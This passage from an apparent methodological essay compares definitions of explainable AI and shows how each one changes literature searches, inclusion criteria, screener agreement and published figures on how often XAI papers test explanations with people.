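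Some definitions are surprisingly broad. Innani and colleagues count a complex network as interpretable at the level of its output if a pathologist can inspect what it produces, such as an outline of every cell nucleus, even though nobody can follow how the network drew it. They also list a calibrated probability as an example of explainability. A bank's estimates are calibrated if, for example, about 31 in 100 applicants given a 31% probability of default do default. By analogy, the 31% could count as explanatory evidence for the refused applicant, although it gives her no reason for the refusal. Most of the other definitions would not accept it as an explanation.

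The profession also doubts that explainability should be compulsory. Innani and colleagues describe a consensus exercise on AI systems that predict features of a cancer or its likely response to treatment. The 37 experts, convened by the European oncology society ESMO, classed performance and generalisability as essential but explainability only as recommended. The reasoning is that doctors can justify using a reproducible tool that has succeeded in clinical trials even without an explanation of every prediction. Innani and colleagues take a middle position, that explainability should be considered for every system but required only for some, depending on the task and the people involved.

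### A literature with no edge

This family of definitions treats explainability as a property of systems, which leaves a reviewer with no natural boundary for the literature. A field has its own journals, conferences and members, but explainability, like security, can come up in a paper about any system. Langer, Oster and Speith (2021) describe the XAI literature as spread across "multiple largely disconnected disciplines", and a definition that covers every system spreads it further by adding papers by people unfamiliar with XAI.

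Past reviews give some idea of the difficulty. Chazette and colleagues found 104 of their 229 papers in a manual search and the other 125, more than half, by following references and citations. They stopped when new papers no longer yielded new concepts, which is a sensible rule for collecting definitions but can't show that they had found most of the relevant papers. Mohseni and colleagues searched for terms as varied as fairness, trust, mental models and debugging. They added their last 80 papers partly to balance their categories, so the share of papers in each category reveals little about how common that kind of research is. They also report reviewing 226 papers, although the three batches they describe add up to 200.

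Definitions don't reliably show which studies belong to the field either. Only 56 of the 105 studies reviewed in *Self-Explainability in Self-Adaptive and Self-Organising Systems* define explainability, explicitly or implicitly. The review defines self-explainability as the ability to generate and output explanations of behaviour at runtime, and 24 of the studies meet that definition. A slightly different definition could have changed that number substantially.

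If explainability is a requirement on every AI system, a review also has to count the systems that fail to meet it. Suppose researchers have published 200 lending systems and 30 of them explain their decisions. A reviewer who searches for "explainable" might find only those 30 and conclude that all lending systems explain their decisions, when only 15% do. To measure how often systems meet the requirement, the reviewer has to start from a list of lending systems, even though most of the papers describing them never mention explanation.

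### The eight test works

Under the broad version in the table, a work counts if it gives a system explainability as ISO/IEC define it, tests for that property, or examines who can demand it. Under the specific version, which uses Chazette and colleagues' definition, a work must also identify who or what explains some aspect of a system and to whom, or test such an explanation.

| Work | Broad | Specific | What decides it |
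|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Feature attribution for a classifier | In | Unclear | The method gives reasons for an output, but it could serve any addressee. |
| 2. Short scoring rule | In | Unclear | ISO/IEC's note covers models that people can interpret, but nobody need explain the rule to anyone. |
| 3. MYCIN | In | In | The program explains its questions to a physician during a consultation. |
| 4. Planner that explains its plan | In | In | The planner answers a user's questions about its choices. |
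| 5. Circuit analysis of a language model | In | Unclear | Readers learn how the model picks a name, but the explainers are researchers. |
| 6. User study of a recommender | In | In | Users receive reasons for a recommendation, and the study compares their responses. |
| 7. Legal analysis of a right to explanation | In | Out | It examines who can demand an explanation, but explains no particular system. |
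| 8. Language model that gives its own reasons | In | In | It tests whether the stated reasons would tell a reader what influenced the answer. |

The broad version suits a review of policy because none of the other families clearly includes the legal analysis. But it includes all eight works, so it doesn't help a screener choose between papers.

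## Turning a definition into a search and a selection rule

A reviewer who has chosen a definition of XAI still has to find the papers that fit it. The usual order is to write down the definition, list the words that authors use for what it covers, choose databases, build a search string, test it on papers known to belong, write inclusion criteria, and have two people screen a sample to see whether they agree. At nearly every step, the reviewer can make a broader or narrower choice. The effect of the definition itself is easiest to see by comparing the verdicts on the eight test works.

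### Nine definitions against eight works

The five families yielded nine definitions, because all but the family based on giving explanations had two versions. A question mark stands for "unclear".

| Definition | 1 Attribution | 2 Scoring rule | 3 MYCIN | 4 Planner | 5 Circuit | 6 User study | 7 Legal analysis | 8 Model's own reasons |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A. Giving explanations | In | ? | In | In | ? | In | Out | In |
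| B. Black box, broad | In | ? | In | ? | In | ? | Out | In |
| C. Black box, narrow | In | Out | Out | Out | Out | ? | Out | ? |
| D. Machine learning, broad | In | In | Out | Out | In | ? | Out | In |
| E. Machine learning, post-hoc | In | Out | Out | Out | In | ? | Out | In |
| F. Safe AI, by topic | In | In | In | In | In | In | Out | In |
| G. Safe AI, by aim | ? | ? | ? | Out | In | Out | ? | In |
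| H. Requirement, broad | In | In | In | In | In | In | In | In |
| I. Requirement, specific | ? | ? | In | In | ? | In | Out | In |

No work is included under all nine definitions. The work on the language model's own reasons is included under eight, the most of any, and the legal analysis under only one.

The overlap of two definitions is the number of works both admit divided by the number at least one admits. A admits works 1, 3, 4, 6 and 8, and D admits works 1, 2, 5 and 8. Both admit two of these seven works, so their overlap is 29%. The next table gives the percentage overlap of every pair, counting "unclear" as not admitted.

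| | B | C | D | E | F | G | H | I |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50 | 20 | 29 | 33 | 71 | 17 | 63 | 80 |
| B | | 25 | 60 | 75 | 57 | 50 | 50 | 33 |
| C | | | 25 | 33 | 14 | 0 | 13 | 0 |
| D | | | | 75 | 57 | 50 | 50 | 14 |
| E | | | | | 43 | 67 | 38 | 17 |
| F | | | | | | 29 | 88 | 57 |
| G | | | | | | | 25 | 20 |
| H | | | | | | | | 50 |

In 25 of the 36 pairs of definitions, the overlap is no more than half, meaning that both definitions admit at most half of the works that either admits. Some low overlaps only reflect a difference in how many works each definition admits. A and C overlap by 20%, but A admits everything that C admits, so a search using A would find every work that someone using C wants. F and H come from different families, and they overlap by 88% mainly because both admit nearly everything.

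The figures are also sensitive to how unclear verdicts are counted, and 16 of the 72 verdicts are unclear. If they all count as inclusions, A, B, F and I admit the same seven works, and the overlap of A and B rises from 50% to 100%. A reviewer who settles the unclear verdicts in writing may change the results more than one who switches to another family.

Eight hand-picked works also cannot show how far two definitions would agree on a whole literature, because the works were chosen for causing disagreement. Suppose a database held 100 papers like the first work and one like each of the other seven. A would admit 104 papers and D 103, with 101 in common, so their overlap would be 95% instead of 29%. A reviewer can use the eight works to find out what two definitions disagree about, but needs a random sample of papers from the search to learn how often they disagree.

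### Writing the definition down

Suppose reviewers want to know whether explainable AI helps people understand credit decisions. They might define a lending system as explainable if it, or another system, gives a specified audience reasons for its outputs. They then need to settle the cases this definition leaves open. They might count a scoring rule that people can read as its own explanation, accept a language model's stated reasons whether or not they are true, and exclude legal analyses.

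A narrow definition suits a question about one kind of technique, and it makes the results easier to combine. A wide definition is easier to change later, because reviewers who have included scoring rules can report them separately or drop them, while adding them after leaving them out takes another search. Either way, reviewers should fix and date the definition before they see any results, or they may adjust it to fit the papers they find.

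### Words and databases

The search terms should come from papers that fit the definition, because many of those papers never use the name of the field. For example, lenders call a scoring rule a "scorecard" and the reasons in a refusal notice "reason codes", and a study of either may not include the words "explainable" or "interpretable".

A search can also include the names of methods. To measure how often scientists use explainability to make discoveries, *Rule of Thumb* (2026) searched for the names of scientific fields combined with "explainable artificial intelligence", "interpretable machine learning" or "SHAP". SHAP is a popular attribution method that uses Shapley values, and a chemist who applies it may not mention explainable AI. But this search favours papers that use SHAP over those that use rival methods, so its results can't show that SHAP is the most popular.

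The choice of databases can narrow a review as much as the definition does. *Mechanist* (2026) warns that researchers in mechanistic interpretability describe closely related mechanisms in different words, and that much of their work appears outside the usual academic databases. Sawant and Krejčí (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks*, therefore searched Google Scholar and the preprint server arXiv. Their criteria exclude surface-level explanations and methods that only perturb a black box, so they would probably reject the attribution work on the list of eight and accept the circuit analysis. Their methods section describes the search string but does not print it, and readers need the exact string to repeat the search.

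Reviewers of more established topics can rely on journal databases. *Decoding the Multimodal Maze* (2025), a review of explainability in models that combine several kinds of data, used both Web of Science and Scopus because their coverage is complementary. Adding a database widens a search only if it holds papers the others lack. A reviewer who wanted legal analyses would gain more from one law database than from a third computer science library.

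### Precision and recall

In a search string, OR joins words for the same idea and widens the search, while AND joins different ideas and narrows it. An asterisk stands for any ending. The credit reviewers might write:

(`explain*` OR `explanat*` OR `interpret*` OR scorecard OR "reason code") AND (credit OR loan OR lending)

Reviewers who want studies with people could add AND (user OR participant OR applicant) to their search, but that would remove a study whose abstract mentions only "40 customers". It is safer to use AND only for ideas that nearly every relevant abstract expresses in predictable words.

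Two measures describe how well a string works:

precision = relevant records found / all records found

recall = relevant records found / all relevant papers in the databases

Suppose the databases hold 50 papers that fit the reviewers' definition. We compare a narrow search string, "explainable AI" AND credit, with the wide one.

| | Narrow string | Wide string |
|---|---|---|
| Records found | 40 | 300 |
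| Relevant records found | 30 | 48 |
| Precision | 30/40 = 75% | 48/300 = 16% |
| Recall | 30/50 = 60% | 48/50 = 96% |

With the wide string, the reviewers read 260 more records and gain 18 papers. At a minute for each title and abstract, that takes a little over four hours, which is not long for a third of the evidence. A broad search can take much longer. *SciLitBench* (2026) grew out of a review of ways to automate literature reviews. A librarian helped develop the review's deliberately broad query, which returned 42,981 records after deduplication, or about 716 hours of reading at the same speed.

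Both measures depend on the definition, because it decides which papers are relevant. Suppose 20 of the 50 relevant papers are about scoring rules and 30 are about post-hoc explanation, and the narrow string finds 2 of the 20 and 28 of the 30. If the reviewers redefine XAI as post-hoc explanation, the same string's recall rises from 60% (30/50) to 93% (28/30). A report of "high recall" therefore means little unless it also gives the definition.

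### Testing the string on known papers

Nobody knows how many relevant papers exist, so reviewers have to estimate recall. They can collect papers they already know are relevant, perhaps from experts or the reference lists of older reviews, and count how many the search string finds. If it finds 17 out of 20, the estimated recall is 85%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 64% to 95%. The known papers should not be the ones the search words came from, or the estimate will be too high. For each paper the string misses, reviewers should check whether the database contains it, because rewording the string can't retrieve a paper that isn't there.

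The eight test works can serve as a small trial of this kind. A title search for "explainable" or "XAI" finds only *Explainable Planning*. Changing it to `explain*` adds the study of film recommendations, whose title begins with "Explaining". It still misses every title with "explanation", which has no "i" after "expla". Adding `explanat*` finds four more works: the attribution method, MYCIN, the legal analysis and the study of language models' own reasons (the last two through their subtitles). The scoring rule and the circuit analysis appear only after the reviewer adds `interpret*`.

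### One search for two words

Nauta, Trienes and colleagues (2022), in *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods*, used exactly these three stems. They noted that some authors distinguish explainability from interpretability, but saw no consensus on how. So they treated the two terms, along with "explainable artificial intelligence" and "interpretable machine learning", as synonyms to avoid missing papers that used different terms.

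In May 2021, they searched titles in DBLP, a computer science bibliography, for papers from 2014 to 2020 at twelve large conferences, including NeurIPS, CVPR and ACL. The search found 606 papers. They removed workshop papers, tutorials and other companion papers, which left 494, and then kept original work that introduced, applied or evaluated a method for explaining a machine-learning model. That left 361 papers, of which 312 introduced a new method. They used only those 312 to calculate statistics on how researchers evaluate new methods, so that papers that only tested existing methods could not skew the results. They drew on all 361 for a catalogue of evaluation techniques.

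About 60% of the records were kept, which is very high precision for a review. Recall is harder to judge. The search missed *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences*, an attribution paper that Nauta and colleagues cite themselves. It appeared at ICML 2017, one of the twelve conferences covered, and was missed only because its title matches none of the search stems. The review included only five papers from 2014 and three from 2015, and Nauta and colleagues suggest that the terms may not yet have been in use. Part of the growth they report after that could come from people adopting the terms.

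Their choice of venues restricted the search much more than their search terms did. The titles of all eight test works match the string, but none appeared in the main programme of those conferences in those years. These venues suit a review whose definition of explanation is limited to machine-learning models. A reviewer who used the same string with a wider definition would also have to change the venues.

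### Three later searches

Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues (2025), in *Unifying VXAI*, wanted to find every automatic metric for judging explanations. They noted that a Google Scholar search for "XAI" returned over 200,000 results, and that authors usually introduce such metrics in papers about something else, without a shared vocabulary. So they searched for surveys and used those to find the original papers. Of the 673 records their database search found, only six entered the review directly. A manual search added 39. The two searches also supplied 535 references, and following up these and further references found along the way added 317 more, for a total of 362.

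The search had low precision, keeping only six of 673 records, but most of the review grew out of those six. The method's weakness is that reference lists lead only to earlier papers. Dembinsky and colleagues did not look for later papers that cited the ones they had included, so they could find a metric too recent for any of the surveys only through the manual search.

*A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare* (Donoso-Guzmán, Kacafírková and colleagues, 2025) used no medical terms in its search string. The reviewers reasoned that abstracts of interdisciplinary papers address several audiences and may not make the medical setting clear, so they checked the setting at the full-text stage. This protected recall, but they had to open 967 papers, out of 1,346, that they then rejected because the application was not in healthcare.

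*Self-Explainability in Self-Adaptive and Self-Organising Systems*, by contrast, built its search string around words beginning with "self-" because authors use several of them for much the same idea.

| Review | Main search terms | Where | Records found | Papers kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nauta and colleagues | `explain*`, `explanat*` or `interpret*` in the title | DBLP, twelve conferences | 606 | 361 |
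| Dembinsky and colleagues | `explain*` or `interpret*` followed by AI or machine learning; and evaluation, metric or quantification; and survey or review | Scopus, IEEE, ACM | 673 | 6 (362 with other routes) |
| Donoso-Guzmán and colleagues | Words for explanation, such as transparency and understanding; for AI systems, including recommender and decision support systems; for people; and for evaluation | Scopus, Web of Science, ACM, IEEE, PubMed | 13,860 (8,226 without duplicates) | 82 |
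| *Self-Explainability in Self-Adaptive and Self-Organising Systems* | `self-expla*`, `self-interpreta*`, `self-diagno*` or `self-reflect*`; and `expla*`; and system; not education | ACM, IEEE, ScienceDirect, Springer | 507 | 105 |

The reviews kept from about 1% to 60% of their records, a range that reflects what the reviewers were looking for as much as how well they searched. Some databases also contributed far more papers than others. In the review of self-explainability, ScienceDirect supplied 64 of the 105 papers and Springer supplied none.

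### Inclusion criteria

A criterion turns part of the definition into a question that a screener can answer from the paper. For the credit review, "Does someone receive reasons for a credit decision, or a model they can read?" is a better question than "Is this explainable AI?" because the screener can point to the sentence that answers it.

Donoso-Guzmán and colleagues wrote criteria of this kind, requiring that a trained model make the predictions, a repeatable computation produce the explanations, and people assess them. They excluded "Wizard of Oz" studies, in which a person secretly plays the part of the AI, arguing that real models and explanation methods have limits that affect how an explanation can be designed. A similar review by Kim and colleagues allows such studies. There is a case for including them, because an invented explanation can show how people respond to a kind that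 no current method produces. Anyone comparing the two reviews should take this difference into account before looking for deeper reasons why their findings differ.

It makes sense to screen abstracts generously and full texts strictly, because a paper wrongly rejected on its abstract is never read in full. Donoso-Guzmán and colleagues passed doubtful abstracts on to the next stage for this reason.

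### Two people and a sample

Criteria that seem clear to their author may not be clear to anyone else. To find out, two people screen the same records independently. Suppose they screen 100, both include 15, both exclude 75, and each includes five that the other excludes. They agree on 90%, but some of that would happen by chance. Each includes 20% of the records, so two people choosing at random at that rate would agree on 0.2 × 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.8 = 68%. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

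kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) = (0.90 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.69

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance. Correcting for chance matters most when few records belong in the review, because two screeners who reject nearly everything will agree on nearly every record.

The ten disagreements are more useful than the number. If eight of them concern scoring rules, the screeners have found a gap in the definition. They should rewrite the criterion and test it on new records, because reusing the same ones would mostly test their memory of the discussion.

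Four of Donoso-Guzmán and colleagues' screeners discussed their disagreements until their agreement passed 0.8 on Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for more than two people. One of them then screened the remaining papers alone. For the review of self-explainability, two people each assessed all 507 records, with a third to settle disputes. Double screening takes about twice the labour, but it catches a screener whose standards drift after the first few hundred abstracts. Reviewers who screen with a language model need to compare its decisions with people's in the same way, on enough records to test each criterion.

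### Signs that a search has gone wrong

If almost every included title contains "explainable" or "XAI", the reviewer has probably filtered on the name of the field, as Altukhi and Pradhan did with their script. The review will then miss known papers on scoring rules, and may report that researchers have neglected interpretable models. Searching again with `interpret*` and reading the first 50 new records will usually show whether the filter excluded relevant papers.

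Filters on other words can distort a finding in the same way. *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans* (2025) reports a search of 18,254 papers. Of these, 253 explicitly mentioned human studies, user experiments or something similar, and 128 of those included an evaluation with people. That is 0.7% of the total, whereas Nauta and colleagues found user studies in 22% of the papers that introduced a method. The two collections are very different, which may explain most of the gap. But a paper in which "twelve radiologists rated the heatmaps" might contain none of the expected terms. If just 2% of the other 18,001 papers had such a study, the true share would be about 2.7%, nearly four times the published figure. A random sample of the discarded papers would show whether the filter missed such studies.

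A search string can also have the opposite fault and match unrelated uses of a word. In abstracts, `explain*` matches "age explained 12% of the variance", `interpret*` matches sign-language interpreters, and `expla*` matches "explant", living tissue moved to a culture dish. The fault shows up as a run of records from fields unrelated to AI. Juric and colleagues' safety query had this problem with fuzzy rules.

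Adding a term for AI usually helps, but it can narrow the search too far. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka found that "mechanistic interpretability" alone returned work on mechanisms from other disciplines, while adding "neural networks" excluded too much, so they added "machine learning" instead. Excluding a term with NOT is riskier. In the review of self-explainability, "NOT education" kept out papers on learning software, but it would also remove a paper on a self-explaining ferry whose abstract mentioned the education of its crew.

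The hardest fault to spot is a definition that the selection criteria ignore, because the search and the counts can both be correct. Dembinsky and colleagues state that they do not consider directly interpretable models, but none of their exclusion rules names such models, so a screener would have to infer the restriction from a phrase about explainability "outside our scope". Most studies in the review of self-explainability also fall outside its definition, but that mismatch was deliberate, because the reviewers wanted to derive the definition from the papers and so could not use it to screen them. Even so, a reader who cites the review as covering 105 self-explaining systems would be wrong about most of them. Readers can check any review for this fault by applying its stated definition to ten of its included papers, chosen at random.

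## Combining and comparing studies that use different definitions

Two reviews can each follow their own definition carefully and still give different answers to the same question. For example, published figures for how often researchers in explainable AI (XAI) test their explanations on people include 0.7%, 11%, 22% and 100%. To compare these figures, a reader needs to know which papers each review counted and what it accepted as a test.

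### Four answers to one question

The lowest figure comes from *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, in which Suh, Hurley and colleagues searched for XAI papers of every kind. The other three reviews covered machine-learning research or interactive systems.

| Review | Papers counted | What counts as a test | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suh and colleagues | 18,254 published papers and preprints in Scopus | An experiment with people, in one of the 253 papers with phrases such as "user evaluation" in the title or abstract | 0.7% |
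| Moshkovitz and colleagues | 617 papers at three machine-learning conferences, 2023 to 2025 | A claimed user study with real people, as judged by a language model | 11% |
| Nauta and colleagues | 312 papers that introduce a method, at twelve conferences, 2014 to 2020 | A user study in the main text, as judged by the reviewers | 22% |
| Zhang and colleagues | 100 papers on interactive information systems | A study with real users, which every paper needed to be included | 100% |

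Smaller reviews widen the range. Suh and colleagues cite one that found no empirical testing in any of 23 workshop papers, and another that found tests with users in 8 of 25 papers on reinforcement learning (32%).

Zhang and colleagues' figure is 100% because they admitted only studies with users. *Towards Human-centered Explainable AI* (2022) did the same and kept 97 papers from nine conferences. Such reviews can't show how common user studies are, but they can describe them. For example, Zhang and colleagues report that 81 of their 121 studies had fewer than 100 participants and 61 did not give the participants' ages.

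Pooling the four results would be a mistake, because the combined percentage would not describe any real body of research. The fractions in Moshkovitz and colleagues are consistent with about 66 user studies in 614 papers, and Nauta and colleagues' 22% is about 69 of 312. Adding Zhang and colleagues' 100 out of 100 gives 235 of 1,026, or 23%. Adding Suh and colleagues' 128 of 18,254 lowers the percentage to 1.9%.

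### How Suh and colleagues reached 0.7%

Suh and colleagues spent three months developing two Scopus searches with a librarian. The first found 18,254 papers whose title or abstract contained "XAI", or had a word such as "explainable", "interpretable" or "transparent" close to "AI" or "machine learning". The second also required "human", "user" or a similar term just before a word such as "experiment", "evaluation", "feedback" or "interview". It found 253 papers, and three people scored each one. They set aside 16 as off topic, found an evaluation with people in 128, and found none in the other 109.

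The 128 papers make up 54% of the 237 on-topic papers that the team scored, but only 0.7% of the 18,254 from the first search. The 0.7% figure is correct only if none of the papers the team left unread tested anything on people. Suh and colleagues write that fewer than 8 in every 1,000 XAI papers that do not explicitly mention humans provide evidence from tests on people, but all 128 come from the papers that do mention humans.

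The second search does not include the word "study", so it would not match an abstract that said "we ran a user study with 40 participants". If the true share were 11%, as in Moshkovitz and colleagues' sample, the search would have missed about 1,880 papers, or roughly a tenth of those it excluded. That is possible, because the search omits a phrase as common as "user study".

Suh and colleagues acknowledge that their criteria are imprecise, but reply that even a tenfold error would raise the share only to 7%. This is a fair defence of the claim that most XAI papers do not test explanations on people, but it does not support "fewer than 1%". Errors in the first search matter less. It probably found some papers on policy or philosophy, which have no explanation to test, but even if half of the 18,254 papers were of this kind, the share would only double to 1.4%.

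### Did testing on people decline?

The share of papers that tested on people was 22% in Nauta and colleagues' review and 11% in Moshkovitz and colleagues' later one, but these figures don't show that such testing halved, because the reviews cover different conferences. Nauta and colleagues' twelve conferences include several on computer vision, language and the web, while Moshkovitz and colleagues' main figure covers only NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR. Moshkovitz and colleagues also looked at 2025 papers from CVPR and ACL, which are both among Nauta and colleagues' twelve, and found shares of 19% and 20%.

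These are small samples. The reported fractions are consistent with 5 of 26 papers at CVPR and 11 of 56 at ACL, and the 95% confidence interval for CVPR alone runs from about 9% to 38%. Still, the samples suggest that the choice of conferences explains much of the gap. Nauta and colleagues also counted only papers that introduced a method, and did not read appendices, where some researchers report their user studies. A fair test for a decline would apply the same rule to the same conferences in both periods. The labelled papers that Nauta and colleagues have published would be a good starting point.

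Two figures can also be similar by coincidence when they measure different things. Nauta and colleagues cite a review by Nunes and Jannach in which 21% of 190 studies from 1990 to 2017 contained any evaluation beyond toy examples. This is close to Nauta and colleagues' 22%, but it includes evaluations without people, which the 22% excludes. The closest equivalent in Nauta and colleagues' results is about two-thirds, since a third of the papers they reviewed relied on anecdotal examples alone.

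### What counts as a test on people

A stricter rule for what counts as a user study can change a result as much as reviewing a different set of papers. Only 23% of the user studies in Nauta and colleagues' sample involved domain experts, so a reviewer who required such experts would report user studies in 5% of papers instead of 22%. Suh and colleagues accepted any evaluation with people. Of their 128 papers, 13 did not report how many people took part, and some only asked participants whether they thought a method was explainable, or compared it with an obviously bad explanation.

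A looser rule that counts simulated users could raise Moshkovitz and colleagues' figure from 11% to as much as 15%, because they found that 4% of papers claimed to simulate a user study. Reviewers may face this choice more often, because the manifesto *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) 2.0* recommends supplementing human studies with virtual participants based on AI agents.

The definition of XAI also affects the share, but the direction is hard to predict. Suh and colleagues found papers that skipped human tests because their models were supposedly explainable by design. If many papers do this, including interpretable models should lower the share. But in Moshkovitz and colleagues' survey of practitioners, including the nine who had used only interpretable models raises the share from 12% to 16%. Three of those nine had checked their explanations with a user study, compared with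 four of the other 34. These numbers are very small, and the nine may have thought the question was about usefulness rather than correctness.

Whether a low share is a failing also depends on the definition. Suh and colleagues argue that researchers cannot claim to have explained anything until they confirm that someone received and understood the explanation. This is persuasive if XAI means giving explanations to an audience. If it means opening a black box, researchers should first test faithfulness, as 56% of the papers reviewed by Moshkovitz and colleagues claim to do. Nauta and colleagues report a further objection to user studies, that they favour simple explanations that match people's expectations over ones that reflect the network's behaviour. Even Suh and colleagues allow an exception for some scientific work, where experts can check a discovery directly.

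### Reviews of reviews

Some researchers deal with the variety of definitions by surveying existing reviews. Schwalbe and Finzel examined more than 50 surveys and merged their terms into a single taxonomy of XAI methods, which is useful for finding synonyms. For example, "model induction", "model distillation" and "student-teacher approach" can all refer to fitting a surrogate model, so a reviewer can add all three to a search string.

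Merging definitions is riskier when authors use the same word in different senses. Schwalbe and Finzel's glossary calls a model interpretable if people can understand both how it reaches decisions and what it is for. Rudin uses the word for readable models, in contrast to black boxes that need a second model to explain them. A single entry for "interpretability" gives readers a clear meaning but hides which authors meant something else.

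*Tertiary Review on Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2024) merges findings as well as terms. Its reviewers found 229 records in five databases and added one by hand. After removing duplicates and screening, they kept 40 systematic reviews, nearly all published before the end of 2022. They then made grids showing whether anyone has studied each combination of features, such as decision-tree explanations with time series data, and found 14 combinations open to research.

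The grids give newcomers a quick overview of the field, but they hide differences in definition. The reviewers first distinguish explainable from interpretable AI, then treat them as one because the papers they cite may have used the terms interchangeably. An empty cell may mean that nobody has done the research, or that the 40 reviews defined XAI in a way that excluded it. For instance, if all 40 covered only machine learning, a cell for explaining plans would be empty despite decades of research on the topic.

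The reviewers found 27 more reviews in reference lists but did not have time to read them in full. They argue that these are already included "at a meta level" because the reviews they did read cite them. But citing a review does not capture all its findings, so the 27 reviews may already address some of the 14 gaps.

### Papers counted twice

The tertiary review removed 33 duplicates, which were reviews that had turned up in more than one database. Removing them does not help when two different reviews include the same original paper. That overlap does little harm in a yes-or-no grid, because a cell looks the same whether one review or ten reported the research, but adding up counts across reviews can count the same paper more than once.

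Suppose one review covers 60 papers, 12 of them with user studies, and another covers 40, also with 12. Adding them gives 24 user studies in 100 papers, or 24%. But if the reviews share 20 papers, and 10 of those have user studies, there are only 14 user studies in 80 papers, or 17.5%. The 24% figure is too high because papers with user studies were more likely to appear in both reviews and be counted twice.

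The two reviews that include only user studies probably share some papers. Zhang and colleagues searched the ACM's full-text collection, and *Towards Human-centered Explainable AI* covered several ACM conferences, including CHI. A reviewer who combined the sets of 100 and 97 papers could not assume that they contained 197 different papers.

To avoid double counting, a reviewer can list every original paper, note which reviews include it, and count it once. Comparing how two reviews coded the same paper can also reveal differences between them. If one review records a user study and the other does not, either their coding rules differ or one contains a mistake, and the reviewer can read the paper to find out which.

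### The dispute over a single definition

Much of this work would be unnecessary if authors agreed on what the words mean. The XAI 2.0 manifesto describes two camps, one that considers attempts to define the terms futile, impossible, counterproductive or unnecessary, and another that proposes explicit definitions. The manifesto places Lipton in the first camp, although he distinguished three senses of transparency. Someone can consistently separate the senses of a word and doubt that one definition could cover them all.

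The best argument for the first camp is that people need explanations for different purposes. Someone refused a loan wants to know what she could change, while an engineer wants to find a fault, and a definition written for one may not suit the other. Nauta and colleagues write that the type of explanation required may depend on the context, so no definition precisely captures every type. *A System's Approach Taxonomy for User-Centred XAI* (2023) likewise suggests that reviews define explainability differently because their purposes, domains and audiences differ.

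However, a definition can leave the audience and purpose to be specified, as Chazette and colleagues' does. Nauta and colleagues doubted a universal definition but still wrote one that worked for their own review, in which an explanation is a presentation of a model's reasoning, functioning or behaviour in terms people can understand.

In *A Survey of Explainable AI Terminology*, Clinciu and Hastie (2019) argue for standard terms because using "transparency", "intelligibility", "interpretability" and "explainability" interchangeably causes confusion in a rapidly growing field. They also argue that standard terms will matter more as laws and technical standards demand explanations. Moshkovitz and colleagues add that without explicit objectives, researchers cannot compare results or build on them. They call a formal definition of explanation the "holy grail" and suggest first defining one class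 of explanations, such as feature attributions.

Moshkovitz and colleagues also consider the objection that many current methods are too flawed to build foundations on. They reply that foundations can consist of goals and tests for future methods rather than theorems about existing ones. This is a good reason to define what an explanation is for, but less clearly a reason for everyone to use the same definition.

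The second camp's main difficulty is that attempts to unify the terms often add to the variety. Clinciu and Hastie's diagram puts explainability inside transparency and leaves out post-hoc interpretation, the only thing Moshkovitz and colleagues mean by XAI. *A System's Approach Taxonomy for User-Centred XAI* observes that every review offers its own version of explainability, then proposes another, which requires explanations that all types of users can understand. The manifesto warns that completely new usages would probably increase the confusion, but later recommends "a novel, inclusive definition of explainability".

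A third position is that each paper only needs a working glossary. Authors can write one in a paragraph, without waiting for others to agree on the terms. The manifesto calls this a "minimal solution" and describes defining the terms once and for all as preferable. A glossary can also be too thin to help. The one in the tertiary review spells out the abbreviation "XAI" and lists other names for it but does not define it, so readers have to go back to the introduction to learn that it means a set of methods. Even two papers with excellent glossaries may measure different things, in which case a reviewer still could not average their results.

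The third position, however, is the most practical for combining existing studies. A universal definition could help researchers write future papers, but it would not change what earlier researchers meant. If each paper states its definition, a reviewer can sort the papers by definition and recount them. The case for a shared definition is stronger in law, because a bank that could choose its own definition could also decide how much explanation it owed an applicant.

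### A short reporting list

Reviewers can make their own results easier to combine by doing four things:

1. State the definition of XAI word for word, with the decisions on borderline cases. For every percentage, say which papers it is a percentage of and what counted.
2. Code each included paper's own definition by kind, object, audience, purpose and measure of success, and write "none given" where a paper has no definition.
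3. Report the main results separately for each family of definitions, with a row for papers that give none. If some papers belong to two families, say so, because the rows will then add up to more than the total.
4. Repeat the main count under a second definition. Suppose a review of credit decisions covers 20 papers on scoring rules, 12 of which tested them on people, and 30 on post-hoc explanation, 6 of which did. The share is 36% (18 of 50) if XAI includes interpretable models and 20% (6 of 30) if it does not. A reader who has both figures can compare the review with others that use either definition.
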